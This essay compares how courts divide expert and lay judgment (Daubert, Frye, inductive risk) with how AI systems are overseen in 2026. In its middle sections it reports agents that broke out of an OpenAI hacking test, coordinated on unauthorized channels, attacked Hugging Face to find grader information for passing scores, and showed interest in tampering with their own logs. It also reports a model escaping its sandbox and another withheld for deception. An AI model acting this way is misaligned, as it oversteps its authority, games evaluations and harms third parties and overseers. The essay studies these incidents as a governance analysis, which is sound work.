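# Dividing judgments about AI behavior between expert gatekeepers and lay overseers

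## How courts and AI oversight divide the work of judging

Overseeing artificial intelligence largely means making judgments. Someone has to decide whether a safety test measures what its designers think it measures, what a model did in a particular incident and why, whether the company that built it took enough care, and how much risk the public should bear in return for the benefits. Technical training helps a great deal in judging whether a test is sound, but much less in judging how much risk is acceptable. AI governance therefore has to divide the work between specialists and lay overseers, who have no specialist training, such as jurors, legislators or members of a citizens' assembly.

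American courts have divided this kind of work for about a century. Lawsuits over drugs and chemicals often depend on science that most jurors have never studied, yet jurors decide them. The judge therefore acts as a gatekeeper, deciding which expert evidence the jury may consider, and the jury decides what to make of that evidence.

### One expert's testimony, from offer to verdict

Suppose a factory worker falls ill and sues the maker of a solvent. The worker's lawyers offer the court testimony from a toxicologist who believes the solvent caused the illness. Ordinary witnesses tell the jury what they saw or heard, but the toxicologist can legally give an opinion because she knows things the jury does not.

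If the manufacturer objects, the judge must rule on admissibility, meaning whether the jury may hear the opinion at all. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as the Supreme Court read it in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), that ruling depends mainly on whether her methods are reliable and whether she applied them reliably to this case. According to the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter in a reference manual for judges, the side that offers the expert must show reliability by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not. If nobody objects, the judge need not make any findings, so the screening depends on an opponent who has a reason to object.

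The judge leaves it to the jury to decide whether the toxicologist is right. If the manufacturer has a toxicologist who reaches the opposite conclusion by equally respectable methods, the jury hears both. But excluding evidence can in practice decide a case. The families in *Daubert*, who blamed an anti-nausea drug for birth defects, lost without a trial after the judge excluded their evidence on causation.

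If the judge admits the testimony, the manufacturer's lawyer can cross-examine the toxicologist in front of the jury about how large the studies were, how much solvent their subjects breathed in, and who is paying for her time. These questions concern the testimony's weight, which is how much it counts once the jury has heard it. The Supreme Court named cross-examination and contrary evidence among the proper ways to attack testimony that is "shaky but admissible." According to the National Academies, the judge has to settle reliability before weight comes up, so some readers were mistaken to take the phrase as permission to leave doubtful methods to the jury. Several appeals courts also advise judges not to call a witness an "expert" in front of the jury, for fear that jurors will take the title as the court's endorsement.

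The jury is the fact-finder, which means it decides what happened. In a trial without a jury, the judge does this too. Jurors may believe all, part or none of the toxicologist's opinion. They apply a standard of proof, the degree of confidence the law requires before they may find for the side that has to prove its case. In a criminal trial, the standard is proof beyond a reasonable doubt. In most civil suits, it is the preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. In the solvent case, the judge applied this standard to whether the toxicologist's method was reliable, and the jury applies it to whether the solvent made this worker ill. The jury can answer no even if the method was good, for instance because the worker hardly ever handled the solvent. The jury then returns its verdict, which the court can enforce.

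### Who judges AI systems in late 2026

AI has no such single path from claim to verdict. The companies that build AI models make many of the most important judgments internally. On September 28, 2026, for example, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into its chatbot ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to the Reuters report in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorization, or for how it told users about the work it had done (Prokerala, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the company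 saw high levels of deception.

OpenAI built the model, set the standard, ran the tests, interpreted the results and made the decision. In the solvent case, this would be like the manufacturer ruling on the toxicologist's testimony and then serving as the jury. The decision went against the company's commercial interest, which is real evidence that a developer can block its own product. It is weak evidence about how such gatekeeping works in general, because outsiders do not see which models narrowly passed. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* but said that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, also approved, but noted that the published information did not show how likely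 this model was to cause harm.

A developer that sets its own safety requirements can also change them. When OpenAI updated its safety framework in 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which drew criticism (Fortune, 2025). The company has also used its discretion to be more cautious. In August 2026, it paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, OpenAI also cited preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, a threshold the company had defined itself.

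Evaluators are organizations that test AI systems or investigate their behavior from outside. One of the most active is METR, a nonprofit. In 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release, and reviewed parts of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research also spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents internally. In October a METR team began receiving "employee-like access" at Anthropic, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman,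 OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

When outside evaluators get access to a model matters as much as how much they see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) recounts that, until recently, they often tested only the final version, shortly before its public release. Apollo argues that a company may use a model internally long before then, and a test at the end cannot catch harm done in the meantime. The argument is a good one, though Apollo is an evaluator and stands to gain from deeper access.

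Governments also test models. Britain's AI Security Institute examines leading systems before and after launch, but its powers were deliberately modest at first. The trade association techUK (2024) explained at the time that the institute was not a regulator, did not intend its evaluations to label systems "safe" or "unsafe," and left release decisions to developers. In an early account of its lessons, the institute justified this restraint by saying that the science of evaluation was too young to support safety certificates.

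AI developers have begun to face regulators with legal force. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Lawmakers in California and dozens of countries want to go further and make audits by evaluators mandatory, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), and some proposals would have a state approve private verifiers to do the checking. Courts usually get involved later, once someone sues or a prosecutor brings charges. A judge and jury then decide the matter, as in the solvent case, and treat an evaluator's findings about a model as one more piece of expert testimony.

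US senators are lay overseers outside the courtroom. On September 30, 2026, the Senate received written testimony from METR's president, Chris Painter, on incidents involving AI agents, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His evidence reached senators much as the toxicologist's reached the jury, except that no judge had first ruled on its reliability. Ordinary citizens have a smaller part. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) mentions "collective alignment" projects, which gather the public's views on how models should behave, in a list of other mechanisms near the end. Citizens' assemblies are more structured: residents chosen largely by lot hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Nothing in the reports on GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that either kind of public input played a part in that decision.

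### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

AI oversight most resembles a court when an outside evaluator reviews a developer's own argument. For example, Anthropic writes a report on the risks of its models, and METR examines whether the evidence supports the conclusions. A judge does roughly the same with a toxicologist's method. Both reviews are needed because the jurors or legislators who will rely on the conclusion cannot redo the work themselves. Investigations of incidents are also fairly similar to court cases, since they try to establish what happened on a particular occasion.

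The gatekeepers differ, though. A trial judge is a generalist who hears a toxicology dispute one month and a contract dispute the next, draws a government salary and has no stake in either case. An AI evaluator is a specialist, often from the same small professional world as the people whose work they check, and may be paid by the developer. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, though it says that some decline and that payment never depends on the results. It also reviews and approves what assessors publish, to protect confidential information and, it says, to ensure accuracy. METR is funded by donations and says on its donation page that it does not accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, but it does accept free access to models from the companies it assesses.

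Critics think the ties go well beyond money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside from an audit. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, reviewed the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, and found that its employment check misses recent jobs and pending job offers. He also argues that the standard cannot deal with the subtler pressure evaluators feel when they hope to be invited back. These criticisms don't prove that any evaluation was wrong, but a court would worry about a judge in that position even without proof of a bad ruling.

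One problem is that evaluators do two jobs that a trial keeps separate. When METR runs its own tests on a model, it produces evidence, like the toxicologist. When it reviews Anthropic's report, it screens someone else's evidence, like the judge. Courts tolerate paid experts because the other side can cross-examine them and call its own, and a neutral judge rules on objections. When a model is released, no opposing party has a right to see the evidence and object to it. Evaluators have expertise that judges lack, but they can't exclude evidence as a judge can. Gyges emphasizes that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

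Trials also differ from release decisions in that they concern past events. The jury in the solvent case considers one worker's illness, while a company deciding whether to release a model has to predict what it will do for millions of users in situations nobody has tried. Barez told the Science Media Centre that testing cannot reveal everything a model might do in a new situation, and Baronchelli added that tests of single agents can fail to predict how a group of them will behave. Trials do involve some general claims, since the toxicologist must show that the solvent can cause the disease in people generally before anyone asks about this worker. That is somewhat similar to showing what a model tends to do, but the jury never has to say how many future illnesses would be acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company confirmed that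 it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, calls for structured arguments about risk before advanced training continues. Even with an excellent argument of that kind, someone would still have to decide how much risk is too much.

A court expects a verdict from a jury, and may have to hold a second trial if the jurors cannot agree. A citizens' assembly usually advises the government or company that convened it, which can reject the advice. Because the assembly doesn't make the final decision, it is freer than a jury to say that the question was badly put or that it needs more evidence, but it also has less reason to press a technical witness until the answer is clear.

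Trial procedure settles together three questions that AI governance has to settle separately. The first is whether the developer, a paid specialist or a public official should screen tests and claims to decide which deserve a hearing. The second is who then decides whether a company took enough care or whether a model's risks are worth running. The third is how far those decision-makers should rely on the screening, since a juror, a senator or a member of an assembly can treat an evaluator's approval as the answer or as one piece of evidence among several.

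## Questions of fact, questions of value and questions that mix them

The simplest way to divide oversight is to have experts decide questions of fact and the public or its representatives decide questions of value. For example, a toxicologist estimates how many workers a given exposure to a solvent would make ill, and a legislature decides how many illnesses are too many. This rule gives each group the work it seems best at, and it keeps experts from governing and politicians from changing scientific findings.

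The rule works only if four things are true: the questions separate into factual ones and value ones, experts can answer the factual ones, they can do so without making value judgments, and people without credentials have little to add about the facts. Critics have attacked all four premises, mostly in disputes over radiation and toxic chemicals. A break-in by AI agents in July 2026 is a good test case because it raised questions of every type and has now reached a court.

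### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a large test of its models' hacking skills. It launched tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that each work through a task on their own, and meant to keep them isolated. But many found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds then broke into Hugging Face, an outside company.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they looked for other ways to get a passing score. They believed that an automated grader would check their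 transcripts for cheating and hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face, but OpenAI had set up no such check.

The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. But of the 533 agents already on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

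METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions for the investigation. None of them covered whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the intrusion reached or whether the planned repairs would be enough. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took up the safeguards in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company ignored or missed earlier signs of escape, that it learned of the attack only from Hugging Face, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California still has to prove these allegations.

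Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seems to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

The dispute raises at least five questions: what the agents did, why they did it, whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the safeguards were reasonable, and how much risk of this kind is acceptable. The simple rule assigns the first two to experts and the last to the public. It does not clearly assign foreseeability or the reasonableness of the safeguards to either group. These are mixed questions because answering them requires both a finding of fact and either a value judgment or a legal standard.

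### Factual questions that science cannot answer

Even when a question is purely factual, experts may be unable to settle it. In *Science and trans-science*, Weinberg (1972) called questions "trans-scientific" if people can ask them of science but science cannot answer them. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a center of nuclear research, took his main examples from radiation and reactors.

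One of Weinberg's examples concerned the effect of low doses of radiation on mutations in mice. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that standard-setting bodies accepted at the time, would raise the rate by half a percent. Weinberg reported that testing this prediction directly would take about 8 billion mice at the 95% confidence level and 195 million at 60%.

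Reactor accidents posed a similar problem. Engineers estimated the chance of a catastrophe by combining the failure rates of individual parts, and got figures of around one in ten million per reactor per year. Checking such a figure by observation would require running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years just to expect about one accident. The calculation was also suspect because nobody could prove that the engineers had thought of every way a reactor might fail.

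Weinberg stretched the term to cover two different things, the behavior of particular individuals and the question of which science is most worth doing. A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, called his distinction useful but argued for a further one, between questions that science can never answer and questions it cannot answer yet. This correction is fair, and it matters for AI because a developer can run the same model thousands of times, while nobody can rerun a human life from the same starting point to see what the person would do. Some questions about behavior that can't be settled for people can therefore be studied experimentally in AI systems.

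Researchers need access to a model to test it, though. METR could not query the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. With access, outside researchers might have been able to find out whether those agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI may have had good reasons for its decision, but it prevented them from investigating.

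Estimating the chance that the next big test will end in another break-in is closer to Weinberg's reactor example. California alleges 80 losses of control, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and how serious each loss was. Even a good rate would describe models that the company has since replaced. An engineer listing the ways such a test could fail would also have had to anticipate hundreds of supposedly isolated agents finding each other and dividing up the work.

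Weinberg proposed a procedure for each kind of question. Scientists should use debate and peer review to settle whatever science can settle. Trans-scientific questions should go to adversary proceedings, such as the hearings at which opponents of a nuclear plant could question the applicant's witnesses before a licensing board. Questions of value should be left to politics. His example was the supersonic airliner. He thought science had established that more sunlight causes more skin cancer, that a hearing might help with the disputed effect of the exhaust on the ozone layer, and that whether the aircraft was worth building could be decided only through politics.

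The legal scholar Harold Green had objected that members of the public usually come to such hearings knowing less than the applicant. Weinberg answered that the regulator's own staff examined every application closely first. That was a reasonable answer for nuclear reactors in 1972, whose regulator had a large technical staff, but most AI systems have no licensing hearing and no such staff. The scheme also requires someone to rule whether a question is scientific or trans-scientific, and the parties have reasons to dispute that ruling. In *Contested Boundaries in Policy-Relevant Science* (1987), Sheila Jasanoff showed that participants in American regulatory disputes drew these lines where it suited them.

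### Separating risk assessment from risk management

American regulators built a version of the fact-value rule into their procedures. In *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), the National Research Council told agencies to distinguish clearly between assessing a risk and managing it. Risk assessment has four steps, in which scientists ask whether a substance can cause harm, how the harm grows with the dose, how much of the substance people encounter, and what these findings imply for the population. Risk management is deciding what to do about the risk, which also involves cost, law and politics.

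The committee behind the report knew that assessment required judgment. Scientists who have only animal data must choose a method for extrapolating to humans, and often several methods are defensible on the evidence but give very different results. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" and wanted agencies to write guidelines for them in advance, so that nobody could pick a method to suit the case at hand. It also advised against moving assessment into a separate institution. Later users of the report tended to remember the separation without these qualifications.

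A second committee of the Council revised the scheme in *Understanding Risk* (1996), edited by Paul Stern and Harvey Fineberg. It argued that a technically sound assessment can still be useless if it answers a question that the people affected weren't asking. It recommended an "analytic-deliberative" process, in which officials, specialists and affected groups discuss what to study before the analysis begins and resume the discussion as results come in. Involving more people early also gives them more chances to steer the findings, which is the danger the 1983 committee had wanted to reduce.

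The investigation at OpenAI shows why the early stage matters. METR answered seven questions it had agreed on with the company, including one added at OpenAI's request about whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behavior. Hugging Face and California would presumably have wanted to know how well the safeguards worked. METR's answers can be correct in every detail and still leave out what these readers most need to know, because the questions were chosen before anyone had opened a transcript.

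Regulation can also reduce a dispute about values to one technical-looking number. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes the recent revision of the American standard for fine particles in the air, in which the Environmental Protection Agency took three years and had to process 700,000 comments to change a single figure. Epidemiologists can estimate how many people die at each level of pollution, but the Clean Air Act calls for an "adequate" margin of safety, and data alone can't determine how much margin is adequate.

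### How values enter the expert's own work

The criticisms so far are compatible with a modest version of the rule, in which experts answer whatever factual questions they can and hand over the rest. The argument from inductive risk is a more serious objection, because it applies to the factual answers themselves. Inductive risk is the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence.

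Richard Rudner set out the argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept one. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has made a value judgment, even if she doesn't realize it.

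A small calculation makes this exact. According to METR, heavy agent activity caused an outage inside OpenAI on July 4, and a security investigation began the next day. OpenAI paused a number of tests, repaired the weakness it had found, and approved a restart on July 7. Imagine an engineer who has to say whether the repair is secure. Let *p* be the probability that it is, *F* the cost of restarting when it isn't, and *D* the cost of a needless delay when it is. Restarting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and waiting has an expected cost of *pD*. Restarting is the better choice only if

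*p* > *F* / (*F* + *D*).

If a false assurance and a needless delay are equally bad, the engineer should call the repair secure once she is more than 50% sure. If a false assurance is 100 times worse, she needs to be about 99% sure. At 95% confidence, she should therefore call the repair secure in the first case but not in the second, even though the evidence is the same. These numbers are invented, but an engineer who reports only that "the repair is secure" has relied on some such ratio, and her readers can't see which.

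Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report that a hypothesis is, say, 95% probable and let others decide what to do about it. He pointed out that people use the same hypothesis for many purposes. The evidence that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus might be strong enough to justify using it on animals but not on children, so no single threshold could be right for both. On this view, the engineer reports her probability, the company or a regulator supplies *F* and *D*, and judgments of fact remain separate from judgments of value.

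Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 95% means accepting another hypothesis, that 95% is the right figure, so the same problem arises again. Jeffrey's defenders can say that being 95% confident is just a state of mind and doesn't require accepting anything further. They seem to be right on this narrow point.

Heather Douglas gave a better answer to Jeffrey in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by looking at what happens before anyone calculates a probability. Her main case was research on dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, in which pathologists examined slides of rat livers for tumors. Over the years, different groups of pathologists counted different numbers of cancers in the same slides. If a pathologist misjudges borderline slides, calling them malignant exaggerates the danger and calling them benign understates it. She must record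 some judgment, and every later probability depends on it.

METR's investigators faced the same kind of choice. They reported that at least 20% of the agents in their data showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. They added in a footnote that earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included some other forms of tampering, were around 50%. Either figure can be defended. A looser definition catches more deceptive agents but risks accusing others of something they only mentioned in passing. Someone deciding how closely to monitor such systems might react quite differently to 20% than to 50%.

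METR did roughly what Jeffrey would have advised by publishing both numbers, and it helped. Gregor Betz defends this strategy more generally in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), arguing that scientists can hedge their claims until the claims are beyond reasonable doubt. But hedging has limits. METR's investigators relied on AI models to read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and those models made a vast number of small classifications. Nobody could publish the alternatives to each one, and readers would learn very little from a report hedged against all of them.

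In her later book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas limits the role of values in experts' judgments. She argues that values may help experts decide how much evidence is enough but may never serve as evidence. For example, an evaluator may demand stronger proof before calling a potentially dangerous model safe, but she may not treat the expense of a delay as evidence that the model is safe.

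Trial law handles inductive risk by fixing the threshold publicly and in advance. The preponderance standard treats a wrong verdict for either side as equally bad, which corresponds to the 50% threshold in the calculation above. Proof beyond a reasonable doubt reflects the view that convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. Jurors don't choose between these standards. A legislature could similarly specify how confident an AI developer must be in its containment before running a dangerous test. The engineer would then no longer make the largest value judgment, though the small ones in the data would remain.

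### How far expertise extends

The simple rule also depends on everyone knowing who the experts are. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), Harry Collins and Robert Evans wanted to explain why some people without scientific credentials, but not everyone, deserve a say in technical decisions. They distinguished "contributory" expertise, enough knowledge to do the work of a field, from "interactional" expertise, enough to hold an informed conversation with those who do it.

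Collins and Evans take their best-known example from the sociologist Brian Wynne's research on sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after fallout from the Chernobyl disaster reached their hills. The farmers knew how sheep graze on high ground and what restrictions a hill farm could survive. Government scientists largely ignored them and gave poor advice as a result. Collins and Evans concluded that the farmers were experts without certificates. They argued that the important distinction is between people with and without relevant experience, and that a degree is an unreliable guide to who has it.

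In the case of the break-in, this argument counts more people as experts. Hugging Face's engineers don't study the behavior of AI agents for a living, but they know what happened on their own servers, and METR relied partly on their timeline. By the same argument, METR's investigators have contributory expertise in how agents behave, but this gives them no special standing on how much danger other companies should have to put up with.

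Wynne himself objected in *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003) that Collins and Evans took for granted what the issue was and asked only who was qualified to answer. Deciding what a dispute is about often matters most to the public. His objection fits the investigation at OpenAI well, since both Hugging Face and a state official knew enough to choose the seven questions.

### How courts assign mixed questions

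Courts constantly face mixed questions and have to assign each one to someone, even though philosophers haven't agreed on where facts end. In the mid-1990s, the Supreme Court decided two such cases unanimously and assigned the questions in opposite ways.

In *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), prosecutors charged a man with making false statements on federal loan documents. The crime requires that the statement be "material," meaning it could naturally tend to influence the agency's decision. The trial judge told the jury that the statements were material and let them decide the other elements. The Supreme Court held that this violated the defendant's right to have a jury decide every element of the crime. It divided materiality into three questions: what the defendant said, what the agency was deciding, and whether the statement could have influenced the decision. The government agreed that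 jurors could decide the purely factual questions but wanted a judge to apply the legal standard. The Court answered that juries have always applied legal standards to facts.

*Markman v. Westview Instruments* (1996) concerned a patent on a system for tracking clothes through a dry cleaner's. The dispute was over what the patent meant by "inventory." A jury found that the defendant had infringed, but the trial judge overruled the jury because he read the word differently. The Supreme Court held that interpreting a patent is a job for the judge, even though it may involve hearing expert witnesses on what a term means in the trade. The justices found no clear answer in history, so they asked whether judges or juries would do it better. Judges have more practice at reading legal documents, and a patent should mean the same thing everywhere, which is hard to achieve if every jury reads it afresh.

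The cases suggest that "fact" and "law" are partly labels that courts attach after deciding who should answer. Skill and consistency favored the judge in *Markman*, but in *Gaudin* the constitutional protection of a criminal defendant outweighed both. The same reasons could be used to sort questions about AI. The question of what counts as a secure testing environment will recur, and developers need one answer they can plan around, which favors a standing body with technical knowledge. The case for a jury is stronger when the question is whether one company took reasonable care in one week in July, because that question won't recur in the same form.

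The assignments also change over time. Caputo recounts that in 2024 the Supreme Court stopped deferring to federal agencies' interpretations of the law and moved certain cases over civil penalties from agencies to juries. The questions in those cases had not changed. Caputo thinks the Court was trying to return power to institutions that the public can understand, and that this weakened the government's ability to handle technical problems.

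California's suit will probably never reach a jury. Bonta brought it under the state's unfair competition law and its law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms the community. In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that judges decide unfair competition claims, even when the state asks for civil penalties. Judges also traditionally decide whether to order an end to a nuisance. A single generalist is therefore likely to answer both the factual and the mixed questions in what may be the most important AI case of the year.

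### Sorting the questions in the Hugging Face case

| Question | Kind | Who is best placed to answer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agents do? | Fact | Technical investigators; a judge or jury if the parties disagree | Some records are missing, and the totals depend on definitions |
| What moved them? | Fact, partly beyond present science | Technical investigators, with wide margins of error | Written reasoning may not reveal what caused the behavior |
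| Was the harm foreseeable? | Mixed | A judge or jury, after hearing experts | Someone must say how likely and how specific the danger had to be |
| Were the safeguards reasonable? | Mixed | A judge, jury or regulator, after hearing experts | The costs and benefits fall on different people |
| How much such risk is acceptable? | Value, with trans-scientific inputs | A legislature or other lay overseers | Nobody can yet measure the risk |

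The question of what the agents did is the easiest to classify. METR estimated that its data covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the message board, and more records would settle most of the remaining doubts.

The agents' motives are hard to classify. METR had an AI model review 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and tag every motive they expressed. It tagged 97 as wanting information about the grader or access to it, 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. When the model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%, but METR thought these two were often hard to tell apart and had no time to check the tags closely. The tags also describe what the agents wrote, and researchers do not know how reliably a model's written reasoning reflects what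 produced its behavior. "Motive" may not even be the right word for what they are trying to identify. Courts restrict expert opinion about a human defendant's state of mind, and for agents it is unclear what such an opinion would be about.

Foreseeability is harder still, because it is only partly the question of fact it appears to be. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorized message boards during training from May onward, and the outage on July 4 came days before the attack. A court can find out who at the company knew about these events and when. But one of the investigators wrote afterward, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that she had not seen the attack coming. The surprise of a specialist in AI risk is some evidence in OpenAI's favor, but it is limited, because she had no access to the company's internal warnings beforehand and because a person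 can be surprised by the scale of an event while expecting something of the kind.

The law must still choose how specifically to describe what someone should have foreseen. "Agents will escape a test and misuse someone else's computers" was much easier to foresee than "700 agents will organize an attack on Hugging Face." No evidence can show which description the law should use. California negligence law splits the question between judge and jury. Under *Ballard v. Uribe* (1986), the judge asks whether a general category of conduct is likely enough to cause a general kind of harm, and the jury asks whether this defendant should have foreseen this injury.

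Whether the safeguards were reasonable is a more familiar mixed question. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is required when its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, or *B* < *PL*. Each term is hard to apply here. The probability is trans-scientific, and the size of the harm depends on whose losses count. The burden is unusual because the precaution would have defeated the purpose of the test. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its public model from helping with hacking. METR thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though it did not investigate this, but they would also have kept OpenAI from measuring how well the model can hack.

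Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI could use this to argue that it's unfair to demand containment nobody can achieve, while California could argue that a company that can't contain a test shouldn't run it. The dispute would then be about acceptable risk rather than safeguards.

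Acceptable risk is the clearest value question of the five, but the public won't decide it alone. When California judges decide whether something is a nuisance, they weigh the seriousness of the harm against the social usefulness of the conduct. If the suit goes to trial, a judge will have to weigh the value of OpenAI's experiments against the danger to everyone else. Unless legislators make that comparison first by passing a law on such tests, courts will make it case by case.

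### Value choices presented as technical findings

Because values enter expert work at many points, experts can present a value choice as a finding, on purpose or without noticing. Critics call this values laundering. Wendy Wagner described an early form of it in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995), arguing that American agencies exaggerated the role of science in their decisions on toxic chemicals and hid the policy choices involved. The agencies had good reasons to do this, since courts and political opponents find it easier to attack a policy than a calculation.

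The charge also applies to AI, for instance to the "Critical" threshold OpenAI set for hacking ability. A statement that a model falls below this threshold sounds like a measurement, and the tests behind it may be excellent, but OpenAI's choice of threshold reflects how much danger the company was willing to accept for everyone else.

In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) explain why good tests don't answer the complaint. They examine automated systems that help make decisions about people, such as COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool that American judges have used when deciding whether to detain someone before trial. The outside specialists who build such systems make substantive policy decisions without authorization. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that accuracy and expertise affect how well someone uses power but don't establish why that person should have it.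 Their argument applies less strongly to an investigator like METR, whose report binds nobody, than to a developer that sets a threshold and then acts on it.

Governments also present value judgments as facts. In his complaint, Bonta presents the attack's foreseeability as "the simple truth", but foreseeability depends on a legal judgment about how specific a warning has to be. Lawyers routinely write complaints this way, and OpenAI will be able to respond.

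The best protection is for experts to say where they made a choice and what influenced them. METR did this in an unusually frank footnote. Its investigators wrote that they had worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions. The worry is reasonable, but it is also a value judgment about how to balance full disclosure now against access later. Because METR disclosed it, a senator or a judge can take it into account, though it is hard to tell how much to discount the report without knowing which passages the worry changed.

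## The admissibility threshold: what the judge decides before the jury hears evidence

When an expert discloses a judgment call, as METR did, readers still have to work out how much difference it made. Jurors often can't do this when the evidence involves toxicology or statistics, so the judge screens expert evidence first. Since 1923, courts have repeatedly changed what the judge looks for, and a committee of judges and lawyers is now rewriting the rule on how sure the judge has to be.

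### General acceptance

For most of the twentieth century, judges asked whether other experts accepted the method. The test comes from *Frye v. United States*, a murder case that a federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1923. The defendant wanted to use an early lie detector based on blood pressure to show his innocence. The court refused in a short opinion that cited no earlier cases. It held that a scientific principle must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs," and that physiologists and psychologists had not yet accepted this device.

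A judge applying *Frye* only needs to find out what the physiologists think, so she can rule without understanding blood pressure herself. This made the test easy to use, and most American courts were still following it 70 years later. Several states, including New York, still do. California requires general acceptance for new scientific techniques, so general acceptance could become an issue in the state's suit against OpenAI.

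### *Daubert* and the judge's own assessment

The U.S. Supreme Court ended federal courts' use of the *Frye* test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993), a case about the anti-nausea drug Bendectin. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused malformations. The families suing the manufacturer had eight well-qualified experts, who relied on test-tube and animal studies, the drug's chemical resemblance to known causes of birth defects, and new calculations from the published data. The lower courts excluded all of this evidence under *Frye*, partly because nobody had published or peer-reviewed the new calculations.

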